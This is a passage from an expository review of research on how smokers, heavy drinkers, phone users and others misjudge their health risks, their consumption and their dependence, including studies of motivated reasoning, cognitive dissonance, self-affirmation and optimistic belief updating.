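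Krosnick and colleagues also fault the wording of Viscusi's question. It does not specify how much the 100 smokers smoke or for how long, and "because they smoke" is ambiguous when smoking is one of several causes. Asking only how many will get cancer draws attention to the people who do, which tends to raise the estimate. Asking how many will not get it would probably also produce a high number, and the two averages would add up to more than 100. Slovic (2000), in *Rejoinder*, went further and called the numerical answers completely unreliable because they depend so much on how the question is asked.

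Which error matters more depends on which estimate people use when deciding whether to smoke. In three surveys, people who gave higher ratios were more likely to have quit, with a difference of 14 to 18 percentage points between the upper and lower quartiles. Krosnick and colleagues found no such pattern for the absolute estimates. This suggests that smokers think about how much worse off smoking makes them. But people who quit may have raised their estimates afterwards to feel better about the decision. All of these questions also concerned smokers in general, not the respondents' own risk.

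More recent data also show a gap between what people say about their own risk and how they compare it with a non-smoker's. In the survey for *Lung cancer screening beliefs in Armenia* (2023), 71% of respondents agreed that they were at risk of lung cancer over their lifetime. Yet 40.5% thought their risk was about the same as a non-smoker's and another 10.8% thought it was lower, beliefs that would be seriously mistaken for anyone who smokes.

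### The chance of living to 75

Asking smokers about their chances of survival has some advantages over asking about lung cancer. Survival covers every disease that smoking causes, people have reason to think about it when they plan for retirement, and researchers can find out who died. The question also concerns the smoker's own risk, which addresses Slovic's objection.

Schoenbaum (1997), in *Do smokers understand the mortality effects of smoking?*, compared people's estimates of their own chances of reaching 75 with life tables, which show the share of a group expected to survive to each age. The estimates came from people aged 50 to 62 in the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans. He used separate tables for people who had never smoked, former smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers. The first three groups gave estimates close to the tables, but heavy smokers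 put their chances at nearly twice the predicted figure.

This is the most direct evidence that heavy smokers in particular underestimate their danger, but the size of the error is uncertain. People who are unsure tend to answer 50%, which looks optimistic in any group whose real chance of reaching 75 is, say, 30%. The tables may also have understated survival, because they described deaths in the mid-1980s. *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2017) followed 6,758 members of the same study, aged 54 to 65 in 1992, to see who reached 75. On average they had put their chance at 64%, but 73% survived to that age. If most people's expectations matched Schoenbaum's tables and more people survived than expected, the tables were probably too low, perhaps for heavy smokers as well.

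The strongest evidence against Schoenbaum comes from *Are mature smokers misinformed?* (2009), in which Khwaja, Silverman and colleagues asked people aged 50 to 70 to estimate their chances of survival and of various illnesses and disabilities. They used the Health and Retirement Study to estimate an objective probability for each individual, rather than using a life table for a whole group. Smokers were well informed or somewhat too pessimistic. Khwaja and colleagues concluded that mistaken beliefs about health do not explain why older smokers keep smoking.

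Nonsmokers can also be pessimistic about their survival, however, and such pessimism can hide an error about smoking. *Smoking, Education and the Ability to Predict Own Survival Probabilities* (Arpino, Bordone and Scherbov, 2017) used deaths recorded up to 2013 to estimate the chances that 23,895 Americans aged 50 to 89 would reach a target age. Current smokers expected shorter lives than people who had never smoked, giving themselves an average chance of 55% against 61%, but they were also the group most likely to overestimate their chances.

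The 6-point difference between smokers' and non-smokers' estimates is too small. Among less educated people, who made up most of the sample, the model implies that smokers died at about two and a half times the rate of otherwise similar people who had never smoked. Suppose 75% of people who never smoked reach a certain age. Only about 49% of smokers would then reach it, a difference of 26 points. The non-smokers' estimate of 61% would be too pessimistic by 14 points, and the smokers' estimate of 55% too optimistic by 6. If both estimates were 6 points lower, the smokers' average would be right, but the difference between the groups would still reflect less than a quarter of the effect of smoking.

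Other studies that compare expectations with deaths also find that smokers underestimate the effect of smoking on their survival. Wang (2014), in *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations*, found that people give less weight to smoking and their own health than death rates justify, and more weight to their age, their race and how long their parents lived. *Individuals' survival expectations and actual mortality*, which linked Dutch survey answers to official records, similarly found that people underestimated the risks from smoking, drinking and obesity.

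These answers have some predictive value. Smith, Taylor and Sloan (2001) found in *Longevity expectations and death* that people who later died had given themselves lower chances of survival in earlier interviews. People also lowered their estimates as death approached and after a serious new illness. Smokers may therefore revise their expectations when they fall ill, while taking too little account of how likely smoking is to make them ill.

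Arpino and colleagues did not know how many cigarettes their smokers smoked, so their average combines people who smoke five a day with people who smoke forty. The heaviest smokers have the lowest chance of reaching old age. Their expectations probably don't fall as steeply, since smokers' estimates of lung cancer risk are about the same however much they smoke. That would make the heaviest smokers the most over-optimistic, as Schoenbaum found.

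## How well people judge their own consumption and dependence

Most researchers who survey smokers' beliefs assume that people know how much they smoke, and few ask whether they expect to stop. Smokers who are wrong about how much they smoke or whether they will stop can misjudge their own risk even if they know the death rates exactly. Cigarettes are easy to count because they come in packets of twenty. Drinking is harder to measure because glasses vary in size, and hardly anyone counts the minutes they spend on a phone.

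### Heavy drinkers who think they drink an average amount

*Normative misperceptions about alcohol use in the general population of drinkers* (Garnett, Crane and colleagues, 2015) reports on an online survey of 9,820 drinkers in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Participants took the AUDIT, a ten-question test of how much people drink and what harm it has caused. A score of 16 to 19 out of 40 counts as harmful drinking, and 20 or more suggests possible dependence. Participants also compared their drinking with that of other recent drinkers, on a nine-step scale from the lowest 10% to the top 10%. Among harmful drinkers, 36.6% thought they drank an average amount or less, as did 25.4% of those who scored 20 or more.

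About three-quarters of the drinkers at risk of dependence knew that they drank more than average, though many did not realise how much more. Garnett and colleagues compared drinkers' answers with their actual rank in the survey and found that those at risk of dependence placed themselves 1.4 steps too low on average, while low-risk drinkers placed themselves 0.8 steps too high.

Guessing could produce some of this pattern, since heavy users who guess tend to place themselves too low and light users too high. Nearly two-thirds of the sample also scored above the low-risk range for drinking, which Garnett and colleagues think made underestimation look more common than it is in the general population. But the sample's heavy drinking could also have hidden some underestimation, because a man who ranks in the middle of such a sample would rank much higher among ordinary drinkers.

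A heavy drinker can also misjudge how much he drinks relative to others, even if he observes his friends accurately. Suppose he has ten friends who drink, and five of them drink more than he does. He concludes that he is about average, which is true among these friends. But they are not a random sample of drinkers. He met some of them in bars, and friends who disliked drinking may have drifted away.

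Even a man who judged his drinking by comparing himself with strangers in a bar would get a distorted picture, because frequent customers are more likely to be there when he looks. If a bar has 100 customers, 20 of whom come five nights a week and 80 of whom come once, the regulars make 100 of the 180 weekly visits. On a typical night, about 56% of the people there are regulars, although regulars are only 20% of the customers. Someone who looks around will think that coming five nights a week is normal. He also won't count people who never go to bars.

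*A Qualitative Evaluation of the Acceptability of a Tailored Smartphone Alcohol Intervention* describes interviews with former members of the armed forces who had tried an app that compared their drinking with other people's. One man called himself a moderate drinker because many people he knew drank more. Another did not see himself as a big drinker, although his AUDIT score of 14 was in the hazardous range. When the app ranked his drinking above that of about 60% of the population, he decided that "the population are good liars!" People may well understate their drinking in surveys, but he doubted the statistics more readily than his own impression.

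Students may make a similar mistake. *Smartphone-Based Intervention Targeting Norms and Risk Perception Among University Students* reports on 1,770 students in Switzerland with unhealthy drinking habits. About 78% of them overestimated how much other people of their age and sex drank. Their average guess was 8.65 drinks a week, almost the same as the 8.59 they drank themselves. On average, they rated the risk to their own health at 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 10. That may be roughly right for many of them, since they averaged little more than a drink a day, though they drank heavily on three or four days a month.

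*Perception of tobacco, cannabis, and alcohol use of others* found that people who use more of these substances also tend to think others use more. This may be because heavy users know other heavy users. Thinking that everyone drinks may also make people feel freer to drink.

Half of the Swiss students received an app designed to change their beliefs about other people's drinking and about the risks. Over six months, the app group's average fell from 8.93 to 7.11 drinks a week, while the control group's fell from 8.25 to 7.68. The app may have worked in other ways, so this does not prove that mistaken beliefs had kept the students drinking. Garnett and colleagues recommend correcting only people who underrate their own drinking, presumably because light drinkers might drink more if they learned that most people drink more than they do.

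### Reported screen time and device logs

For phones and social media, researchers can check people's reports of their use against the device's log. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 such comparisons from 44 studies. The average correlation was 0.38, so people's reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use had a lower correlation with logged use, at 0.25. That is less surprising, because someone can have trouble controlling a habit that takes little time.

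Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. Reported use was too high in 23 cases, too low in another 23, and within 5% of the log in only three. Logs can also be wrong, for example when they count an app running in the background, but Parry and colleagues still consider them more reliable than self-reports. People check their phones many times a day, often while doing something else, and these short moments are hard to remember and add up.

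A weak correlation between logged and estimated phone use produces large errors among heavy users, even if the group's average estimate is right. Suppose people average four hours a day in both the logs and their estimates, with a standard deviation of two hours in each and a correlation of 0.38. People whose phones logged eight hours would then report about five and a half on average, since 4 + 0.38 × 4 ≈ 5.5. By the same calculation, people who *reported* eight hours would have logged about five and a half on average. Heavy users therefore appear to underestimate their use if a researcher identifies them by their logs, and to overestimate it if she identifies them by their answers.

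However, the errors may be partly systematic. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used their devices, and one in which it varied with their well-being. If unhappy people misjudge their screen time differently from happy people, a survey could find a link between screen time and unhappiness that would not appear in the logs.

### Whether one can stop

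Ray's risk also depends on whether he will quit. By the estimates of Crispo and colleagues, his chance of lung cancer by 75 is about 5.6% if he stops now and 15.7% if he never does. If he is 80% sure that he will stop this year, and would otherwise never stop, he should put his risk at

0.8 × 5.6% + 0.2 × 15.7% ≈ 7.6%.

If his real chance of stopping is only 10%, his risk is about 14.7%. He has underestimated that risk by nearly half, even though he is right about what cigarettes do.

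Young smokers, at least, seem to be bad at predicting whether they will quit. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), cite figures showing that 56% of American smokers in their last year of high school said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations barely predicted the outcome, since 74% of those who expected to have quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

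People may make such forecasts when stopping looks easy. In a 2008 experiment described in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, Sayette and colleagues found that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a later strong craving. Psychologists call this a hot–cold empathy gap because people in a calm ("cold") state fail to anticipate how a strong ("hot") urge will change their preferences. For example, a smoker who resolves to quit just after the last cigarette of the evening is calm, but will have to keep the resolution when the craving returns the next morning.

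People can also overestimate their dependence. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* mentions evidence that smokers who are craving a cigarette overestimate how much they will want one in the future. A smoker's opinion about whether he can stop may therefore depend on how long ago he last smoked, and surveys of smokers' beliefs rarely take this into account.

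The study was about preference reversal, in which someone plans to wait for a larger reward but then takes a smaller one because it is available immediately. Among people dependent on nicotine, those with poorer insight into their own judgements tended to be less sensitive to these reversals. A smoker who does not notice that he keeps changing his mind has little reason to take precautions, such as not keeping cigarettes in the house. But the rewards in the experiment were money, and the smokers were free to smoke beforehand, so the results show little about decisions made during a craving.

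Phone users make a milder version of the same mistake. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomized experiment with American smartphone users and found that people tended to underestimate their future phone use. But they were partly aware of the problem. When the researchers let them limit their future screen time, they did so and cut their use substantially. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

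### Meeting the criteria and seeing no need for treatment

The best figures on how many people fail to recognise a drinking or drug problem come from an annual US survey run by a government agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). SAMHSA (2026) estimated that 44.6 million people aged 12 or older, or 15.3% of that population, had a substance use disorder in 2025. *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders*, a summary by the American nonprofit Addiction Policy Forum, reports that 94.5% of adults with a disorder, or 34.9 million people, neither sought treatment nor thought they should get it.

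The 94.5% is slightly misleading because it evidently covers only adults with a disorder who received no treatment. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) reports 42.7 million adults with a disorder, and 34.9 million is 82% of them. The percentage also can't show whether recognition is improving, because SAMHSA changed its questions about treatment during 2024. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the 2025 figures on unmet need are not comparable with those from earlier years.

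People who see no need for treatment may be right. Just over half of the disorders (54.1%) were mild, meaning the person had two or three of eleven symptoms, and many people with so few symptoms may recover on their own. But 36.3 million people saw no need for treatment (the 34.9 million adults plus 1.4 million adolescents who gave the same answers), and only about 24 million people had a mild disorder. So at least 12 million people with a moderate or severe disorder, about 60% of everyone in that group, saw no need for treatment.

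The survey also asked adults whether they had ever had a problem with drugs or alcohol, which measures more directly whether they recognise one. Only 30.6 million thought they had, although 42.7 million met the criteria for a disorder in the past year alone. So at least 12 million adults, more than a quarter of those with a current disorder, did not think they had ever had a problem. The true number is probably much higher, because 22.3 million of the 30.6 million considered themselves recovered or in recovery, and many of them presumably no longer had a disorder.

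SAMHSA identifies disorders from people's own answers about their symptoms, so these people had reported their symptoms without concluding that they had a problem. The survey probably misses some of the most complete cases of denial, because someone who conceals his symptoms or fails to notice them may not be counted as having a disorder.

SAMHSA also published people's reasons for going without treatment, but only for the about 2 million adults who thought they needed it. Of these, 82.5% thought they should be able to handle their drinking or drug use on their own, and 68.4% were not ready to stop or cut back. The first answer may mean they were confident they could stop, or only that they felt they ought to be able to.

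### People who wrongly think they are addicted

Some people overestimate their dependence. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) describes research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood on Instagram users in the US. In a survey of 380 adults, 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% met the researchers' criteria. By that standard, at least 16 of every 18 people who believed they were addicted were wrong. The two percentages do not show whether the people who met the criteria believed they were addicted.

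The criteria are open to dispute. Esther Rincón, a psychologist who commented on the research, points out that neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes an addiction to social media, so researchers have to rely on questionnaires. People who say they are addicted may mean only that they use Instagram more than they would like, which could be true. The participants were 44 years old on average, so the results might differ for teenagers.

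Anderson and Wood also ran an experiment with 824 people. Those who first reflected on their addiction to Instagram felt less in control of their use, and guiltier about it, than those who did not. Calling a habit an addiction may therefore make people less confident that they can change it. But the reported effects were on feelings, and people who feel less in control do not necessarily use the app more.

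The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues have studied people who watch pornography but disapprove of it. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment and pharmacological treatment of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder* summarises this work and related studies. People who think pornography is wrong are more likely to say they are addicted to it, and they seem to take any use as a sign of addiction. Case studies suggest that some seek treatment even though they watch a normal amount or very little. Distress that comes only from moral or religious concerns is not enough to meet the diagnostic criteria.

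However, people who disapprove of pornography may still be right that their own use is a problem. In Grubbs's model, outlined in *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms*, people can come to see their use as a problem because they have lost control of it, because it conflicts with their values, or both. Researchers also disagree about how common problematic use is. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* cites estimates from a 42-country survey that range from 3.2% to 16.6% of people, and notes a continuing dispute over whether problematic use is an addiction.

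Hotchkiss (2021), in *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress*, compared 350 religious and 114 non-religious adults who had sought an assessment for pornography addiction. The non-religious spent more time watching pornography, but the religious scored higher on a scale of sexual compulsivity, as Grubbs's work would predict. The scale relies on people's own accounts of their self-control, however, so disapproval of pornography could raise the score without any difference in behaviour. Time is not a reliable measure of compulsion either, since the non-religious adults who scored as compulsive did not watch significantly more than the rest of the non-religious group.

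### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Part of the difference between drinkers and Instagram users comes from how common the problem is in each group studied. If 2 in 100 Instagram users are addicted, 98 can wrongly report an addiction and only 2 can wrongly deny one. When everyone in a group has the problem, as in the top category of heart risk, the only possible error is to deny it. Surveys of ordinary users are therefore likely to find mostly overestimation, and studies of the heaviest users mostly underestimation, even if both groups judge themselves equally badly.

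Admitting to some habits is also riskier than admitting to others. SAMHSA found that among US adults who thought they needed treatment for drinking or drug use but did not get it, 41.4% worried about what people would think or say, and 34.9% feared consequences such as losing their job, home or children. A person who claims to be addicted to Instagram risks very little, and the claim may even serve as an excuse. News coverage of social media also often uses the word "addiction", which Anderson and Wood suggest is one reason so many users apply it to themselves.

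Whether someone has tried to stop may also affect how dependent he thinks he is. A man who has never tried to give up drinking has no failures to remember, and if all his friends drink, nobody is likely to suggest that he try, so he can easily believe that he could stop whenever he liked. A man who thinks pornography is sinful may repeatedly try to give it up and fail, even if he watches less than most people. He has more evidence than the drinker that he has lost control, although a clinician might find nothing to treat.

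## Explanations from motive: how people defend a habit

A heavy drinker who thinks he drinks an average amount may simply have the wrong facts about other people, but he also has something to lose by learning the right ones. Many psychologists explain beliefs like his by motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Applied to Ray and his cigarettes, the explanation has three premises:

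1. Ray wants to go on smoking, and he also wants to think of himself as healthy and sensible.
2. Evidence that smoking will harm him makes it hard to do both.
3. He therefore judges this evidence more harshly than he would judge equally good evidence for a conclusion he liked.

The first two premises could be true of a smoker who weighed the evidence fairly, so most of the experiments test the third. That premise is hard to test because people also judge evidence harshly when it contradicts what they already believe. A woman who has long thought coffee harmless has some reason to distrust a single article that says otherwise, whether or not she drinks coffee.

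Napper (2005), in *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information*, quotes female students who had just read that their drinking could be raising their risk of breast cancer. One replied that the disease happens to older people and that she would be drinking less by then. Another suspected that the researchers had picked figures that suited them. A third wrote, "I'm sceptical, but maybe it's because I don't want to believe it."

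Most people are probably less aware of their motives than the third student. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. But their wishes affect which memories and rules they look for to build that justification. Ray might recall a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety and not think of an uncle who died at sixty. His memory would be accurate, but he would not notice that his search had been one-sided. If the evidence of harm is strong enough, he may have to accept it anyway.

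### Cognitive dissonance and a poll from 1954

The psychologist Leon Festinger used smokers as a leading example in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Two thoughts are dissonant if one implies the opposite of the other. For anyone who wants to live, "smoking will kill me" implies not smoking, which conflicts with "I smoke." Festinger proposed that dissonance is unpleasant and that people try to reduce it. A smoker can do so by quitting, doubting the evidence, or finding more reasons to smoke. Quitting is hard, so smokers often change their beliefs instead. According to a summary, *Festinger's Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, a smoker who can neither quit nor find reassuring information will keep looking for such information.

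Festinger cited a poll taken in Minnesota in early 1954, soon after newspapers reported a link between cigarettes and lung cancer. Among heavy smokers, 86% thought the link was not proven, compared with 75% of moderate smokers, 68% of light smokers and 55% of non-smokers. Most of the doubters must have known of the research, since 82% of Americans in one Gallup poll that year, and 90% in another, had heard of the reports.

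The poll fits the theory, but it would have looked much the same if smoking had no effect on beliefs. People who found the reports convincing may have quit or cut down, so the remaining heavy smokers would be the doubters. Doubt was also more reasonable in 1954 than it is now.

Early experiments gave the theory mixed support. Feather's *Cognitive dissonance, sensitivity, and evaluation* found that regular smokers were more interested than non-smokers in information about smoking and lung cancer, and no more likely to reject information about the harm. In *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991), a survey of 186 people, smokers knew as many facts about the effects of smoking as non-smokers did. They rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than non-smokers rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. If there was a bias, it affected how they applied the facts to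 themselves.

Later work also changed the theory. Kunda describes evidence that inconsistency alone is not enough to make people change their attitudes. They change them when the inconsistency makes them look foolish, for example because they freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad results. Ray has bought cigarettes for thirty years, so accepting the evidence that smoking is dangerous would also mean admitting to a long series of bad decisions.

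### Coffee drinkers and an unwelcome article

To separate motive from prior belief, Kunda ran an experiment in 1987 in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine raised women's risk of breast cancer and of fibrocystic disease, a condition that causes benign breast lumps. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference. If heavy consumers doubted the article only because they already thought well of caffeine, the men who consumed a lot of it should have doubted it too.

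The women who drank a lot of coffee had one piece of evidence that the men lacked, their own experience of drinking it without noticing any breast disease. A second version of the experiment makes this a less likely explanation for the result. When Kunda described fibrocystic disease as a common condition that some doctors did not consider a disease at all, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. Their experience of coffee was just as relevant in this version, but they had much less to fear.

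The experiment could not show which women were biased. Perhaps the heavy consumers judged the article fairly and the others were too trusting. In a later study, Sherman and Kunda gave some people an article saying that caffeine caused a serious disease and others an article saying that it protected against one. People who consumed little caffeine doubted the protective claim most. So both groups seem to have resisted bad news, and heavy consumers were not simply more sceptical people.

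The doubters may also have been right. Levinson and Dunn (1986) reviewed the medical research and found only weak evidence linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease. They concluded that doctors need not tell otherwise healthy women with the condition to avoid caffeine. A woman who rejected Kunda's article because she liked coffee would have reached a sound conclusion for a bad reason. The same reasoning would lead a smoker to a false conclusion about the harm of smoking.

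Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken studied which parts of a message people criticize. In their 1992 experiment, described by Napper, people read evidence for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease. One version contained mostly evidence for the link, and the other mostly evidence against it. Heavy coffee drinkers, for whom the message was relevant, believed in the link less than the others did, whichever version they read. They also found more weaknesses in the evidence for the link than in the evidence against it, while the others found about the same number in each.

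Sherman and Kunda found a similar pattern. Readers with a reason to dislike the study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and gave lower ratings to particular features, such as the prestige of the institution behind it. Yet they still rated the strong features above the weak ones. They seem to have read carefully but rated everything lower, which supports Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only within limits.

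All these researchers compared people who already differed in how much coffee they drank. Others avoided that problem by inventing a disease. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) explain that Jemmott and colleagues told people they did or did not have a fictitious enzyme deficiency, about which nobody could have prior beliefs. Those told they had it rated it as less serious. According to Napper, they also rated the test as less accurate, and in a later experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people with the bad result spent longer examining their test strips and tried more often to repeat the test.

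Retesting may also be sensible, since most healthy people have good reason to be surprised by a bad result, and a mistaken diagnosis could be harmful. Ditto and Lopez suggested that people think harder about any unwelcome information and so notice more of its flaws, which is not quite the same as believing what they want. This would still distort Ray's view, because if he looks for mistakes only in the studies that alarm him, the reassuring ones will seem better than they are.

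Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, tested the role of motive outside health. In three experiments, people tended to describe success in self-flattering ways only when they were under pressure to maintain their self-esteem. The experimenters created this pressure, so differences in people's prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the result.

### The reasons smokers give

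In 2004, Oakes and colleagues sorted smokers' justifications into four types, and Guillaumier and colleagues used the same statements in their Sydney survey. The table gives one slightly shortened statement of each type.

| Type | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Air pollution, petrol and diesel fumes cause more lung cancer than smoking does. | 22% |
| Worth it | You have to die of something, so why not enjoy yourself and smoke? | 14% |
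| Bulletproof | Healthy food and regular exercise can overcome the harms of smoking. | 23% |
| Jungle | It is dangerous to walk across the street. | 47% |

Only the bulletproof statements are self-exempting in the narrow sense, because smokers who agree with them accept the danger but have a reason to think they will escape it. Another bulletproof statement, which 9.9% agreed with, is that doctors will have found cures before the smoker falls ill.

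The "jungle" statements were the most popular, but they are also the easiest to agree with without being biased. Crossing the street is dangerous, and a smoker can say so without drawing any conclusion about cigarettes. A better sign of a mistake is that 25% agreed that smoking is no more risky than lots of other things people do. The four types are only approximate. When Guillaumier and colleagues grouped the answers statistically, without specifying the types in advance, the results suggested six groups, although most statements fitted the original four.

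An earlier survey in western Sydney shows that people can hold such beliefs while knowing the risks well. *Self-exempting beliefs about smoking and health* (Chapman, Wong and Smith, 1993) found that 27.9% of smokers accepted that smoking made five diseases more likely, compared with 42.1% of ex-smokers. But more than a quarter of all smokers, which must be nearly everyone in that 27.9%, accepted all five and still held a set of self-exempting beliefs. The typical smoker agreed with five of 14 such beliefs, and the typical ex-smoker with three.

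### Whether the beliefs come first

Chapman and colleagues thought becoming an ex-smoker involves giving up these beliefs, but their survey could not show when that happens. Losing faith in the excuses may lead people to quit, or they may drop the excuses after quitting because they no longer need them. Perhaps the people who quit never believed them much.

In a survey by Guillaumier and colleagues, smokers with no plan to quit scored an average of 2.3 for bulletproof beliefs, on a scale from 1 ("totally disagree") to 5 ("totally agree"). Those thinking of quitting within six months scored 1.7, so both groups tended to disagree with the beliefs. After adjusting for how much people enjoyed smoking, how heavily they smoked and how happy they were to be smokers, only skeptic beliefs still predicted intentions to quit. Guillaumier and colleagues acknowledge that having no intention to quit may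 produce the beliefs.

To find out which comes first, researchers need to question the same people more than once. In *Do risk-minimizing beliefs about smoking inhibit quitting?*, Borland, Yong and colleagues (2009) repeatedly surveyed 13,324 smokers in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia. They separated bulletproof beliefs from the other three types, which they called risk-minimizing. Smokers who held risk-minimizing beliefs were less likely to try to quit by the next survey. This suggests that the beliefs help keep people smoking, though part of the effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for other known predictors of quitting. Among people who did try, neither kind of belief consistently predicted who would succeed. Borland and colleagues concluded that correcting risk-minimizing beliefs might help more people quit, but that correcting the belief that one is personally exempt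 may matter less.

There is better evidence that smoking affects the beliefs people use to justify it. Fotuhi and colleagues (2013), in *Patterns of cognitive dissonance-reducing beliefs among smokers*, followed smokers in the same four countries over three surveys. People who smoked throughout gave the most justifications. Those who quit gave fewer than they had as smokers, and those who then relapsed began to give more again. A fixed difference between gullible and sceptical people cannot explain this, because the same people's answers changed with their smoking.

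Functional beliefs rose more after relapse than risk-minimizing beliefs did. *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* defines functional beliefs as those about perceived benefits, such as better concentration or less stress. A relapsed smoker may find it easier to praise cigarettes than to deny that they are dangerous. But he may also be describing his experience correctly. Someone addicted to nicotine becomes tense without it, so a cigarette does calm him, though this benefit disappears once he has been free of nicotine for some time.

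*Relapse and risk perception among members of a smoking cessation clinic* (1991) describes a study that measured beliefs three times during a quitting programme and again six months later. Participants who had relapsed by then had lowered their view of the risks of smoking. Those still abstinent had instead lowered their estimate of how likely they were to get smoking-related illnesses if they did not smoke. Each group had moved towards the more comforting belief for people in its position. Forgetting the clinic's warnings does not explain these changes in beliefs about disease, because it should have made both groups less worried about smoking.

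In a later study of smokers at such clinics, Gibbons and colleagues found that perceived risk fell significantly after a relapse only among people with high self-esteem. Relapsers who came to see less risk also tended to keep their self-esteem. This fits the idea that they were protecting their good opinion of themselves, although people who easily forgave a lapse might also worry less about disease.

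### Removing the threat

If Ray rejects evidence to protect his opinion of himself, he should accept more of it when that opinion is secure for some other reason. This prediction comes from the psychologist Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation, which holds that people want to see themselves as good and competent overall. Remembering that they are kind or loyal should therefore make it easier to admit that they have been foolish about cigarettes. The theory offers an unusually direct test of motive. Writing about one's kindness conveys no information about smoking or coffee, so it should not reduce people's doubts about the evidence if those doubts come only from prior beliefs.

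*Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information* (1998) describes an experiment in which 66 female students read evidence for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease. Half of them first answered questions about their past acts of kindness. Among the frequent caffeine drinkers, those who answered these questions were more open to the evidence and less biased in judging it. Self-affirmation may also affect behavior. Social Science Space's *Restoring Self Worth Encourages Healthy Behaviors* (2015) describes an experiment in which 59% of factory workers who completed an affirmation task took a leaflet on quitting smoking, compared with 37% of those who did not, though taking a leaflet is a much smaller step than quitting.

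Napper's own results were mixed. In her first experiment, female students who had affirmed themselves saw more risk in their drinking and had stronger intentions to cut down, and the differences lasted up to a month. In another, affirmation made people less sensitive to whether the arguments in a message were strong or weak. This does not fit the theory well, because people who have stopped defending themselves should be better at telling good evidence from bad, whereas people who are merely in an agreeable mood might accept both. Overall, Napper thought three of her four main studies supported the view that affirmation reduces bias.

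*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (Epton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) combined 144 experimental tests and found that self-affirmation has a small average effect. It raised acceptance of health messages by 0.17 standard deviations, intentions by 0.14 and healthy behaviour by 0.32. An effect of 0.17 would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 up by about seven places. Behaviour changed more than acceptance did, which is odd if affirmation works by making people accept the message. Some of the behavioural effect may have another cause, or may come from small studies that journals published because their results were striking.

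These figures may still understate defensiveness, because a few minutes of writing about one's values may remove only a little of the threat, and many of the people in such experiments had no serious habit to defend. The results support the idea that motive plays some part, but they are a poor measure of how large that part is among heavy users.

### Learning from good and bad news

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues proposed a more general mechanism in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They argued that people learn more from good news about their future than from bad news. If so, people could remain too optimistic even after receiving accurate information.

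In their experiment, 19 volunteers estimated their own chance of experiencing 80 bad events, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for someone in similar circumstances. Later they estimated their own chances again. Call the first estimate E₁, the average shown P, and the second estimate E₂. If P was lower than E₁, the researchers counted it as good news, and if P was higher, as bad news. They then calculated how far each person had moved in the expected direction:

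update after good news = E₁ − E₂

update after bad news = E₂ − E₁

Someone who first estimates her risk at 40%, sees a figure of 30% and then says 32% has lowered her estimate by 8 points after good news. If she first says 20%, sees 30% and then says 23%, she has raised it by 3 points after bad news. On average, the volunteers changed their estimates more after good news, and they remembered the good and bad figures about equally well.

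Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) objected in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the method can find this pattern in people who reason well. A person's risk may differ from the average for good reasons, so the average can be good news even if it is higher than her estimate for herself.

Suppose Anna thinks the average risk of some disease is 30%. She puts her own at 20% because nobody in her family has had it. Her sensible rule is to keep her own estimate at two-thirds of the average. Here is how she would respond to four possible figures for the average.

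| Average shown | Anna's new estimate | Sharot's label | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | Good news | 10 |
| 25% | 16.7% | Bad news | −3.3 |
| 35% | 23.3% | Bad news | 3.3 |
| 45% | 30% | Bad news | 10 |

She treats good and bad news alike, but her mean update is 10 points after news labelled "good" and only 3.3 after news labelled "bad", so she looks three times as responsive to good news. The second row is mislabelled, because a figure of 25% is good news for someone who expected 30%. If the labels depended on her estimate of the average instead, the mean update would be 6.7 points for each kind.

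Shah and colleagues also used simulations to show that people who follow Bayes' theorem can seem optimistic in this task. They ran five experiments, some of which included good events, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in several analyses. They added that every available method of analysis, including those they used, had serious weaknesses.

Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They classified news as good or bad using people's estimates of the average, which deals with Anna's case, and still found larger updates after good news. They also argued that the experiments with good events contained confounds, and that people updated optimistically about such events once the confounds were corrected. Marks and Baines (2017) also reported optimistic updating with good events.

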